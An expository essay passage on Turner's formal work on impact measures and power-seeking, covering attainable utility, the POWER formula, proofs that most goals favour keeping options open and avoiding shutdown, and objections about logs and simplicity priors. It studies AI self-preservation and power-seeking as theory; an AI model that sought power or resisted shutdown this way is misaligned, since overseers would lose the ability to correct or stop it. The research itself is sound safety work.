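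The formalism also defines all these goals for a single body. Each utility function scores the actions and observations of one agent, with its particular sensors and controls. A human and an alien have different sensors and controls, so their lists of goals would not contain the same functions. Turner used the AI system's attainable utilities as a stand-in for humanity's, and thought this gave more desirable behaviour than measuring ours directly. The two can differ a good deal. Connecting a robot to the internet might greatly increase what it could achieve for nearly any goal, while its owners noticed no change in their prospects.

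### Power as a common currency

Turner suspected that the particular goals might matter very little. He theorized that the penalty works for advanced agents because there is a "common utility achievement currency of power". An agent that gains control of a factory becomes better able to make paperclips, paint cars or do almost anything else, so the gain would show up in a measure of its ability to achieve any of those goals. If he was right, the problem of the weights would also be less serious, because different sets of goals would give similar answers.

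Turner also considered the extreme case of a list that contains only one goal. One version uses the agent's own goal, so that an agent making paperclips tries to make them without changing how many it *could* make. The other uses a function that gives 1 whenever the agent is not switched off. He described this as measuring the agent's power directly. He found the second case plausible enough to suggest that the full penalty would capture shifts in power, even though most of its weight would fall on goals unlike human ones.

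We can test the second version on the paint example. If nobody is going to switch the robot off, it stays on whether it paints the square, enters the closet or does nothing. Both actions then get a penalty of 0, whereas the four goals gave penalties of 1/4 and 1/2. The robot can do much less once it is trapped in the closet, but the goal of staying on doesn't reflect that loss.

Turner could fairly answer that the room is too small. In a richer world, an agent stuck in a closet could not recharge its battery or repair itself, so its chances of staying on would fall. He also expected the method to be less reliable for less intelligent agents, because they would not model how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. But even in a richer world, an agent's power can change without changing its chances of staying on. An agent already certain to stay on for the whole period gains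 nothing by this measure from a billion dollars, though the money would help it achieve many other goals.

Whether a common currency exists therefore depends on the environment and where the goals lie. TurnTrout later illustrated instrumental convergence with an airport. A person who lives near one and wants to travel quickly to a random place on Earth will usually go through it. Closing the airport would affect most of these trips, but not a visit to the neighbours.

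In *Reframing Impact*, TurnTrout separated the idea from the formulas. He asked readers to imagine an agent that loses points for changing its power, in the ordinary sense of the word. Such an agent would avoid building lots of factories or copying itself, but could improve its method of making paperclips. He considered this a conceptual solution and said he had not fully worked out how to implement it. The 2018 essay had opened by proposing a "closed-form solution to low impact", one that a designer could write down as a formula. At the end of the series, TurnTrout gave only a 25% probability that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophes exists.

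### The attainable utility landscape

In the same series, Turner called the attainable utilities of all kinds of goals, taken together, the attainable utility landscape. People choosing a site for a settlement ask about drinking water, fertile soil and goods to trade, and each question is about how well they could achieve a different goal there. They can raise one of these attainable utilities by cultivating the soil, or lower another by polluting the water.

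TurnTrout proved that in a deterministic Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the landscape contains exactly the same information as the environment. His proof uses what he calls possibilities. A possibility lists how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a given policy, with later visits discounted.

His simplest example has three states. From state 1 the agent must move to state 2 or state 3, where it stays forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, the current visit to state 1 counts as 1, and staying in state 2 from the next step onwards counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9. State 1 therefore has two possibilities, (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9). Multiplying each state's reward by its entry and adding the results gives a total for each possibility, and the attainable utility of a reward function is the larger total.

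This table gives the attainable utility from each state for three goals, each of which assigns a reward of 1 to a single state.

| Reward only in | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| State 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who had only this table and the discount rate could reconstruct the environment. The two 10s mean the agent can stay in state 2 or state 3 forever. The 9s are 0.9 times 10, so both states are one step from state 1. The 1 means the agent can never return to state 1 after leaving it, and the zeros mean it cannot cross between states 2 and 3. Turner proved that, in general, an environment can be reconstructed this way from as many reward functions as it has states, except for the names of its states and actions. Conversely, anyone who knows the environment can calculate the attainable utility of every goal.

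This supports agreement better than the 2018 theorem does. A human and an alien with the same beliefs about such an environment could each work out the whole table, including the rows for goals neither has. So they could agree about how any event would affect a paperclip maker or a Pebblehoarder. But it covers only a narrow class of environments, and Turner had wanted a measure that would work in any computable environment.

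Two observers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which move has the larger impact, because they may weight the goals differently. Moving from state 1 to state 2 changes the three attainable utilities by −1, +1 and −9, while moving from state 1 to state 3 changes them by −1, −9 and +1. If all three goals have equal weight, the average change, ignoring signs, is about 3.7 for either move. If the goal of being in state 2 has 90% of the weight and the other two have 5% each, the weighted average is 1.4 for the move to state 2 and 8.2 for the move to state 3.

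Economists face a similar problem when they measure the cost of living. People buy different things, so a complete list of prices does not determine how much that cost has risen, and statisticians have to choose a basket of goods. A goal distribution plays the same role as the basket by assigning weights to goals. When every attainable utility falls, as happens under Turner's rule when an agent is switched off, the weights can affect the size of the change but not its direction.

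Not every change helps everyone or hurts everyone. Turner also proved that opportunity cost exists in these environments whenever some state offers more than one possibility. So wherever an agent has a meaningful choice, some action makes it better able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another. Agents with those two goals might both call the action impactful, but they would disagree about whether it made them better able to get what they want.

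The three-state environment is symmetric because swapping the names of states 2 and 3 leaves its structure unchanged. The structure therefore gives no reason to treat one move as more important than the other. If state 2 led to several further states and state 3 led nowhere, the moves would no longer be equivalent, and one could ask whether more goals favour moving to state 2.

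## Proofs from symmetries in the environment

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) worked out the conditions under which the action that keeps more options open is best for more goals. At the time, some researchers expected capable AI systems to seek power, while others thought this fear came from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and his co-authors wanted to show that the layout of an environment can be enough to make keeping options open the best policy for most goals, whatever the agent's instincts.

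### Eight states and the ways through them

The paper's main example has eight states, which can be pictured as places in a small building. A robot starts in the hall. It can go left into one wing, right into another, or into a dead end, D, where it stays forever. It can never return to the hall. Each wing has an entrance and two rooms. In the right wing, the robot can stay in either room, R1 or R2, and can move between them any number of times. In the left wing, it can stay in L1 or go to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step.

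Before giving any state in the building a reward, Turner and colleagues describe what the robot can do, using visit distributions. A visit distribution lists the discounted visits to each state, and Turner's earlier work called it a "possibility". If γ is 0.9, the visits in each list add up to 10. From D the robot has one visit distribution, with all 10 visits to D. From L1 it has two. It can stay at L1 for all 10 visits, or alternate between L1 and L2, which gives about 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. From R1 it can stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or walk to R2 and remain there, which gives one visit to R1 and nine to R2.

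Alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than settling in whichever room has the higher reward. The paper calls such a visit distribution dominated, and it can be left out of the proofs. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because it is the best policy for a robot that only wants to be in L2.

### The POWER formula

Once the states have rewards, the average attainable utility over a goal distribution is a natural first measure of power, but Turner and colleagues found two faults in it. It includes the reward of the state the robot already occupies, which the robot can no longer affect. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their definition corrects both:

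POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the attainable utility of the reward function R from state s, and the average is taken over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The remaining steps have weights that sum to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot in D receives the same random reward forever, so the POWER of D is 1/2. From R1 the robot can settle in the better of two rooms. Two random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces with the same average length, so the larger number averages 2/3, which is the POWER of R1. In general, the largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). The POWER of L1 is between those of D and R1, at about 0.59 when γ is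 0.9, because a robot that gets the most reward in L2 can be there only every other step.

Turner and colleagues also proved that POWER changes little when an agent takes a step it can immediately reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For a patient robot with γ = 0.99, crossing a room changes its POWER by no more than 0.01. This fits the intuition that a robot moving around should score low on an impact measure.

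### How the goal distribution changes the ranking

The values 1/2 and 2/3 hold for uniformly random rewards. Turner and colleagues state that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution", and give an extreme example in which the distribution contains only the goal of being in D. D then has a POWER of 1, the most of any state, and R1 has a POWER of 0.

A much smaller change can also reverse the order. Suppose the goal of being in D has weight w, and the uniformly random goals share the rest. The POWER of D is then w + (1 − w)/2, and that of R1 is 2(1 − w)/3, so D has more POWER when w is greater than 1/7. If w is 0.2, D has 0.6 and R1 has about 0.53. But agents who care about the long run would still do better from R1 for about 53% of the goals by weight, because two-thirds of the uniformly random goals give R1 or R2 a higher reward than D. Moving the robot from R1 to D would therefore raise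 its POWER but make things worse for most of the goals by weight.

POWER also depends on patience. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 essay that presented an early version of the theory, Turner imagines two roommates who make a deal. One chooses today's ice cream shop, which gives short-term power, and the other chooses where they will live next year, which gives long-term power. An impatient agent and a patient one could therefore disagree about which of the same two states gives more power.

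An agent's knowledge also affects what it can achieve, but the formula ignores this by assuming that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say that the reader has the power to win. In their example, the agent has an astronomically large number of actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From a second state, a single action leads to each of two rare final states, and all the others lead to a third. For patient agents with uniformly random goals, POWER is 2/3 at the first state and 3/4 at the second. An agent that has not found the two rare actions can reach only one final state from the second state, so it achieves an average of 1/2 there. The paper therefore defines a variant of POWER based on the policies an agent knows. Under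 this variant, an expert and a beginner with identical bodies could rank the two states in opposite orders.

### Relabelling and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues still wanted to justify the intuition that R1 offers more than D or L1. They did so by moving a goal's rewards to different states and looking at what happens to the goal.

One relabelling swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leaves the other four states unchanged. With γ at 0.9, a robot that wants only to be in L1 has an attainable utility of 10 from L1 and 0 from R1. After the swap, it wants only to be in R1, and its attainable utility is 0 from L1 and 10 from R1. The swap likewise turns each goal for which L1 is the better starting point into a different goal for which R1 is better.

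The reverse is not always true, because R1 can be better both before and after the swap. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has 0.8 and the other states have 0. The robot can attain 9 from R1 and 8 from L1. After the swap, L2 has the reward of 1 and R1 has 0.8. The robot can now attain 8 from R1 but only about 4.7 from L1, because it can't stay in L2.

The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals obtained by permuting its rewards among the states. If all eight states have different rewards, the orbit contains 40,320 goals. The goal of being in one particular state has an orbit of only eight, one for each state. The orbit of a goal distribution is the set of distributions obtained by permuting the rewards of all its goals in the same way.

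Turner and colleagues explain the precise meaning of "most" in the theorems as a vote among the members of an orbit. Each member votes for whichever of two states it gives more POWER, and abstains if they have equal POWER. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if it does not lose this vote in any orbit. In the orbit of eight single-state goals, R1 beats D by two votes to one, with five abstentions, and ties with L1 at two votes each.

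A state can therefore satisfy the definition with only half of the votes cast. The definition also counts every relabelling equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur in practice than others. When rewards are uniformly random, relabelling leaves their distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the result of the vote applies to that distribution itself.

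### The conditions for the theorems

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. It requires a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, leaves any others unchanged, and turns every undominated visit distribution from the first state into a visit distribution available from the second. The second state then "contains a copy" of the first state's options, and it has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions at every discount rate. If the second state also has an undominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse statement is false. R1 meets both conditions when compared with L1, since a robot can stay in R2 but not in L2.

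The proof uses the swap to pair each distribution that gives the smaller set of options more POWER with its own partner in the orbit, which gives the larger set more. So at least as many distributions in the orbit favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. But the result compares only two states at a time. The distributions that rank L1 above D need not be the ones that rank R1 above L1, so the proposition does not show that most distributions rank all three states in the same order.

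Proposition 6.9 assumes that the visit distributions that begin with going right contain a copy of those that begin with going left. If the robot cannot return to the hall after going left, going right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If the hall has no other way into either wing, going right is optimal at least as often as going left for most distributions over reward functions. This second result could fail if there were a back door, because the quickest way to R1 might be through it.

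Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options without adding any, so the result suggests that leaving it intact for now is better for most goals. Earlier researchers had used breaking a vase as a standard example of a side effect, and this argument against breaking it does not depend on people liking vases.

How often an action is optimal also depends on how patient the agent is. In Turner's 2019 essay, an agent can eat candy or wait, and if it waits, it can choose between chocolate and a hug. With uniformly random rewards, waiting is optimal for half the goals if the agent looks only one step ahead. As the agent becomes more patient (γ approaches 1), the share rises to two-thirds, because two of the three final outcomes require waiting.

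Theorem 6.13 concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so only the pattern they settle into matters, such as staying in R1 or alternating between L1 and L2. The theorem compares two sets of these patterns, where one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. It also requires that the two sets share no states with any other undominated pattern. Under these conditions, for most distributions, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one.

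Turner and colleagues used this to show that, for any state an agent could stay in forever, ending up somewhere else is better in the long run for most goals. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a state it can never leave, so avoiding shutdown is better for most goals. In an example from the 2019 essay, an agent could settle in any of 11 states, including shutdown. If rewards are uniformly random, shutdown has the highest reward for only 1/11 of goals. Turner also analyses a position in noughts and crosses where one move continues the game and can lead to five final boards, while each of five other moves ends it. For a patient agent with random preferences over final boards, the continuing move is best for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%.

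These results describe where an agent settles, not the route it takes there. A robot may well pass through the middle of a room even if few goals would lead it to stay there forever. The results also cover only goals that assign rewards to states, and leave out goals about the agent's history of actions.

### When more POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though it measures how well they can do. Turner and colleagues showed this with a small example. A one-way path with three resting places, A, B and C, gives the same numbers as theirs. An agent at the start can step to A or take a shortcut directly to B. From A it can go on to B, and from B to C.

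For a patient agent with uniformly random rewards, the POWER of A is 3/4, because the agent can still choose the best of three places. The POWER of B is 2/3. But stepping to A is optimal only if A has the highest reward, which is true for 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, the agent should take the shortcut, because going through A would delay reaching the place with the highest reward.

The symmetry that theorem 6.13 requires is missing here because both actions lead to B and C. If each action led to its own separate set of resting places, the larger set would have more POWER and a better chance of containing the best resting place.

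The example separates the number of goals that favour an action from how much is at stake for each. An agent that likes A best loses something permanently by taking the shortcut, while an agent that likes C best loses only one step by going through A, which hardly affects its average over a long enough future. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a median. POWER is a mean, so a large loss to a few agents can outweigh a tiny gain to many, whereas a majority vote about actions ignores the size of the losses.

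### Change in POWER and change in attainable utility

The claim that all goal-directed agents would agree on what impact means replaces Turner's change in attainable utility with a change in power. A simple calculation shows that these two changes can differ even when everyone accepts the same goal distribution.

Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in either of two places, and then an event leaves it stuck in a third. The places' rewards are independent and uniformly random. The event hurts the agent if either of the lost places has a higher reward than the new one, and helps it otherwise. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so the event hurts the agent under 2/3 of goals and helps it under 1/3.

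POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a drop of 1/6. The mean absolute change is larger. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger minus their sum, and here the larger is the best of the three rewards, which averages 3/4. The mean absolute change is therefore 2 × 3/4 − 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/3, twice the drop in POWER. Averaged over all goals, the losses come to 1/4 and the gains to 1/12. Subtracting the gains from the losses gives the drop in POWER, and adding them gives the mean absolute change.

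Now suppose the agent starts with only one place available, and the event replaces it with another. A scholarship that paid only for medicine might now pay only for law. If the two rewards are independent and uniformly random, the event is worse for half of the goals and better for the other half, and POWER stays at 1/2. But the mean absolute change in reward is again 1/3. An agent that wanted to be a doctor and one that wanted to be a lawyer would both call the event a big deal, although their POWER has not changed.

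If an agent can reach n places before the event and only one new place after it, the event hurts n/(n + 1) of goals. The mean absolute change exceeds the fall in POWER by 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and this gap shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Lasting options before the event | Share of goals hurt | Fall in POWER | Mean absolute change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
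| 3 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two measures almost coincide when an event destroys nearly all of an agent's options, as death does. They differ most when an event replaces some options with others, as many ordinary decisions about jobs and homes do.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls the mean absolute change "attainable utility distance" and proves that it is always at least as large as the change in average attainable utility. The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) estimates this distance from a sample of goals. An AUP agent would therefore expect a penalty for switching the scholarship, while an agent penalised only for changes in POWER would not.

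He also proved that under any continuous goal distribution, the distance between two different states is always greater than zero. Every change of state therefore matters to some of these goals, so agents with all of them could never agree that a change had no impact. But the distance is less than 1 between states that can reach each other in one step, while the upper limit for any two states is 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that limit is 100, so a reversible step counts for little compared with the largest changes.

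Turner also showed in the thesis that when γ equals 1, no action can be expected to raise an agent's POWER. If the agent can earn a fortune by working for ten years, its POWER already includes whatever it could do with the money, and the years of work do not reduce it. The agent can preserve or reduce its POWER, and luck can raise it, but only if bad luck would have lowered it. We would ordinarily say that a person who has earned a fortune has gained power, but in this model the gain appears only when we compare earning the money with an alternative, such as wasting the ten years.

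### Agents that do not act optimally

The 2021 theorems assume that agents act optimally, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

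They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Suppose the game can end in only three ways, with death, a cherry or an apple, and the player's utilities for these are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit gets it in the other four. So for each utility function that makes death the best outcome, two relabelled versions make it best to survive.

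Their main theorem generalises this count. Suppose each input leading to the smaller set can be relabelled in n ways that lead to the larger set, and the relabelled inputs are all different, even when they come from different starting inputs. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs that favour the larger set as inputs that favour the smaller one. If n is 3, at least three-quarters of the inputs that favour either set favour the larger one, whereas the 2021 theorems guaranteed only half. Adding a third fruit to the Pac-Man example would make the share exactly three-quarters.

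The theorem covers procedures quite unlike an optimal planner. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples tries actions, learns their rewards and then repeats the action that seems best. Another picks a final outcome at random, whatever its utility function. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

They also examined the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a temple and collects treasure. Suppose an agent earns rewards for keys and swords, and the first room contains a key but no sword. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword, but only if it can learn how. DQN, an early deep-learning system, was not good enough at exploring to learn this, but a later algorithm called Go-Explore was. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better learning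 systems to be more retargetable and so to show stronger tendencies. That would make capable agents' behavior easier to predict, but two agents can both leave the room without agreeing on why leaving is important.

### Turner's later judgement

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the 2019 essay. He still found it beautiful, and judged it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour.

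In the theorems, an agent maximises the reward function it is given. In training, a reward changes the system's parameters, which makes some behaviour more likely. Turner compared the role of reward to that of a learning rate, which controls how much a system changes in response to each example. A system rewarded for collecting coins might come to want coins, but it might instead learn to run to the right, where the coins usually were. We therefore cannot count the reward functions that favour survival to work out how many trained systems will try to survive. Turner thought the 2022 paper treated reward more realistically. That paper suggests that different rewards would probably still produce different internal goals, but presents this as speculation.

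His objection doesn't affect the mathematics for agents that do have the goals in question. XYZ, the robot that loves pebbles, is stipulated to have that goal, so nothing about training could change whether pebbles turning into obsidian is bad for it. The objection matters when we choose a goal distribution to represent real machines. Reward functions with uniformly random values may be a poor guide to the goals of trained systems, and the ranking of states by POWER can change when the distribution changes.

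### Optimal choices and judgments of impact

The theorems about actions concern what is optimal for most goals. A Pac-Man player that wants the cherry and one that wants the apple both avoid the ghost. Each can work this out from its own goal, without considering the other's or knowing what POWER is. The procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two-thirds of the time, without making any judgments about impact.

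Proposition 6.6 comes closer to a result about impact because it compares states, and an event can move an agent from one state to another whether or not the agent chose it. It also applies to distributions that contain a single goal, for which POWER is how well the agent can do from the next step onwards. So if an event takes away options and leaves only a copy of some of them, it harms at least as many of the relabelled goals in any goal's orbit as it helps. This supports some agreement about whether the event is bad, but a bare majority is much less than the "almost any agent" in Turner's definition of objective impact. To get close to unanimity, the options lost must greatly outnumber those that remain.

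Even a large majority is a majority of relabelled goals, but an agent maximises its own values and not relabelled versions of them, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The player that wants the cherry would need some further reason to average over goals it does not have, such as wanting to predict what its rivals will fight over. But to predict that, it would need to know which goals its rivals actually have, and giving equal weight to every relabelling could mislead it.

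## Which goals are counted: proofs that the agreement can vanish

In the building with the hall and two wings, each goal assigned scores to places. A goal could instead score everything the agent sees along the way, or even the actions it takes, and we would then be counting a different set of relabelled goals. In 2021, Turner worked out how three such choices affect instrumental convergence in the same environment and got a different answer for each.

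### An agent that flips pixels

Turner's agent looks through a webcam at a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels. It has 50 turns, and on each turn it flips one pixel of its choice. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control until the end. Turner asks which first move is better for more goals.

Suppose first that a goal scores the whole series of pictures the agent sees, which Turner calls an observation history. After opening with pixel 1, the agent sees the same series whatever it does. After opening with pixel 2, it has 49 free choices among 10,000 pixels, so it can produce 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, different series. With n equal to 10¹⁹⁶, the counting rule from the Pac-Man example, which Turner also gives in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, implies that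 at most about 1 in 10¹⁹⁶ of the relabelled versions of any goal favour dying.

He estimates that picking the same atom twice at random from the whole universe is about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely than finding a goal that favours dying. Commenters on the essay noted that this comparison assumes all goals are equally likely, which the counting rule does not.

The effect can be enormous even if the agent survives. If the first move limited the agent to two working pixels, it could still produce about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ series, but the unrestricted agent's options contain more than 10¹⁸⁰ copies of that set.

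In a smaller version, the picture has four pixels, all black, and the agent has three turns, so two choices remain after the opening move. An agent that opened with pixel 2 can produce 4 × 4 = 16 series of pictures, while one that opened with pixel 1 can produce only one. If each of these 17 series is given an independent random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so 16 in 17 goals favour survival.

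Next, suppose that goals score only the last picture, which also shows whether the agent is alive. Goals over states work this way if the agent stays in its final state forever and wants the highest average reward. The 16 series end in only seven different pictures, because flipping pixel 3 and then pixel 4 has the same result as flipping them in the other order, and flipping any pixel twice cancels out. So 7 in 8 goals favour survival.

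Finally, suppose that goals score the agent's actions as well as what it sees. A dead agent can still choose pixels, although its choices have no effect, so a goal can rank "3, then 4" above "4, then 3" for its own sake. Either opening leads to 16 such action-observation histories, so only half of goals favour survival.

| What goals score (four pixels) | Goals favouring survival, 3 turns | Goals favouring survival, 50 turns |
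|---|---|---|
| The series of pictures | 16/17 | all but about 1 in 10²⁹ |
| The last picture | 7/8 | 8/9 |
| Actions and pictures | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the last picture after 50 turns, Turner gives 16/17 because he counts all 16 patterns that four pixels can form. The correct figure is 8/9, because the agent flips exactly one pixel per turn, so the number of white pixels after 50 turns is always even and the agent can reach only eight of the patterns. His comparison still holds, since the number of series grows exponentially with the length of the game, while the number of last pictures soon stops growing. He describes convergence as strong for goals over observation histories, moderate for goals over states and nonexistent for goals over action-observation histories.

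With values between 0 and 1, the best of 16 series averages 16/17, or about 0.94, while the dead agent's only series averages 0.5, so dying lowers average attainable utility by 0.44. If goals score actions too, the best history averages 0.94 after either opening, so dying does not change the average. For a single goal, the typical difference between the two openings is about 0.06, and it shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Almost all agents with such goals would therefore agree that their own death is not a big deal, because each can still get nearly everything it wants by choosing the right sequence of dead buttons.

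### Goals about one's own actions

Turner's proof for the last row of the table swaps the values of histories. In a deterministic environment, each sequence of actions produces one action-observation history, and the same number of histories follows every opening. One can therefore swap the values of all the histories that begin with death with the values of those that begin with pixel 2. This turns every goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa, so in every orbit exactly as many goals favour death as favour survival.

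When goals don't depend on actions, swapping values no longer pairs goals that favour death evenly with goals that favour survival. In the three-turn game, one can swap the value of the dead agent's only series with that of any of the 16 others, so each goal that favours death has 16 partners that favour survival. No swap works equally well in the other direction.

If goals can score actions in any way, no action is best under most of them. Turner said the best behaviour for a random goal of this kind would look like random twitching. He expected much the same in environments that involve chance, though he did not work out the details.

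This is awkward for *Towards a New Impact Measure*, because every goal in that essay scores actions together with observations. Death still counted as a large impact in the essay, partly because Turner required every goal to give an empty record a score of 0. A comment on the essay also shows how easily such goals satisfy its "no free attainable utility" theorem. For any action, even blinking, some goal gives 1 to every history that begins with that action and 0 to every history that begins with doing nothing.

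One could reply that an agent with such a goal hardly has a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". We can describe each as maximising a utility function that gives 1 for doing what it was going to do anyway. But Shah did not count them as goal-directed, and most people would agree with him. So if the claim is about goal-directed agents, we have a reason to leave these goals out that doesn't depend on human values.

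That would settle the matter if actions and outcomes were always separate, but Turner himself noted that they need not be. A goal that scores only observations can also score actions if the agent's next observation shows what it has just done, as it always does for a robot that can see its own hands.

### A log of every action

A reader who posts as Ofer raised this difficulty with Turner before Turner published the pixel example. Ofer's version is about POWER when each state's reward is random and independent of the others.

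His argument can be illustrated with the building from the previous section, where the dead end D had less POWER than the rooms in the right wing. Suppose an engineer installs a device that records every button the robot presses and does nothing else. A full description of the state must now include the record, so "in D, having pressed A" and "in D, having pressed B" are different states, and each gets its own random reward. If the robot has the same buttons everywhere, every state leads to the same number of new states, and paths that split never meet again. The states form a tree with a constant branching factor. The tree ahead looks the same from every state, so all states have equal POWER, including those in D and the right wing.

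Ofer thought it absurd that a device with no influence on anything could eliminate instrumental convergence, however large and complex the environment. He blamed this result on the practice of giving every state an independent random reward, and did not conclude that instrumental convergence is an illusion.

He also thought that complex worlds might contain such a record even if nobody had installed one. He imagined a model of the Earth in which a state lists the position of every atom and the agent acts by producing text. Each text would disturb the atoms differently. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, the past can be worked out from a complete description of the present, so past actions could always be recovered unless two actions had exactly the same effect.

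Turner accepted that POWER is equal everywhere in such a model. But he pointed out that the model with the log has many more goals than the one without it. If we carry over the original goals, none of which depend on the log, the robot is as badly off in D as before. The incentives disappear only when we add goals that depend on what the log contains. Turner thought the goals people might give an AI system are highly structured, nothing like random preferences over its past actions. He challenged Ofer to write a reward for states of Pac-Man under which a patient player would start by circling the level anticlockwise. Such rewards exist but are hard to write down, whereas with a log one can simply reward the right first entries.

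Ofer asked why a log should be special, since a security camera in the robot's room also records what the robot does, and the recording is an ordinary part of the world. Turner answered that a camera stops recording choices once the robot is destroyed, so the usual reasons to avoid death still apply. He called Ofer's log supernatural because it would go on recording the choices of an agent that had been blown up.

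To get around this, Ofer replaced death with confinement. Suppose someone seals the robot in a box that is tiny compared with the rest of the world. The robot can still leave traces by moving around inside, but it can't change anything outside, so for most purposes confinement is equivalent to death. Yet if the traces count as part of the state, the confined robot can reach as many different states as a free one.

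Ofer's argument shows that giving every state an equal chance is not neutral, because the result depends on what we count as a state. A detail that influences nothing can turn a large majority into a tie. Turner's reply shows that the tie comes from adding goals, not from any change in the robot's circumstances. A robot that wants to be in R1 loses just as much by entering D, whatever the log contains. Turner later granted Ofer's point about worlds that run backwards, noting that if the agent can observe the whole state, such worlds are basically the same as the case where goals score actions.

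Two observers could therefore agree on all the physics and still disagree about whether sealing the robot in a box takes away its POWER, if one includes the traces in the state and the other leaves them out.

### Giving simple goals more weight

Ofer himself suggested weighting each goal by the chance of meeting an AI system that pursues it. He thought this should involve a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals with short descriptions, as Turner's 2018 penalty did. Such a prior would greatly reduce the influence of most goals about the log, because their descriptions are long. For example, a goal that gives an unrelated value to every possible sequence of ten two-way choices needs a table with 1,024 entries.

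Turner was not convinced that this would be enough, because some goals about the log have very short descriptions, such as "the first three entries are A, B, A". Ofer replied that a few such examples prove little, because a goal that scores everything equally is also short and also gives an agent no reason to seek anything.

Turner had proved a lower bound on the weight of power-seeking goals under a simplicity prior. Suppose that a relabelling φ turns each goal that does not favour power into one that does. A program for the new goal can consist of the program for the old one followed by instructions for the relabelling. The total weight of the power-seeking goals is then at least

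2^−(K(φ) + c)

times the total weight of the others, where K(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the relabelling and c is a constant. If K(φ) + c is 10, power-seeking goals have at least about a thousandth of the weight of the rest. They may have far more, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Shah hoped to do better by using many relabellings at once. In the pixel game, each goal that favours death has a huge number of partners that favour survival, and he suggested that each partner would be only slightly more complex than the original. Ofer pointed out that picking one relabelling from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which divides each partner's weight by 1,024, so all the partners together weigh no more than a single partner would. A program that searches for the relabellings also has to describe the environment, and Ofer estimated that even a very simple environment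 would need far more than 100 bits. That would reduce the guaranteed ratio to less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Shah withdrew his argument, though he still thought it likely that similar results would hold in practice.

His expectation may well be right, because many short descriptions of goals mention things that a living agent can get more of. But nobody in the exchange proved that these descriptions outweigh the short ones that favour a particular action. For goals that score actions, Turner expected a simplicity prior to change the numbers but not the conclusion.

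### Air molecules and painted vases

Researchers working on impact measures had raised a similar problem as a practical concern. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, had proposed relative reachability, a measure that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. When Turner asked for reasons to doubt that impact measures would be useful, she listed irrelevant factors first. Most changes in the real world, such as the dissipation of heat or the movement of air molecules, don't interest anyone. She expected that random utility functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An AUP agent with such auxiliary goals would protect its ability to arrange the air and might give very little weight to its ability to do anything people would notice.

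Turner asked what would happen if the only auxiliary goal were survival. Krakovna agreed that her objection would not apply, since survival is not a randomly chosen goal. Using only survival avoids the air-molecule problem, but it gives up the idea of counting all goals. It also brings back the problem of the robot in the closet, because a penalty based only on survival does not measure the robot's loss of power.

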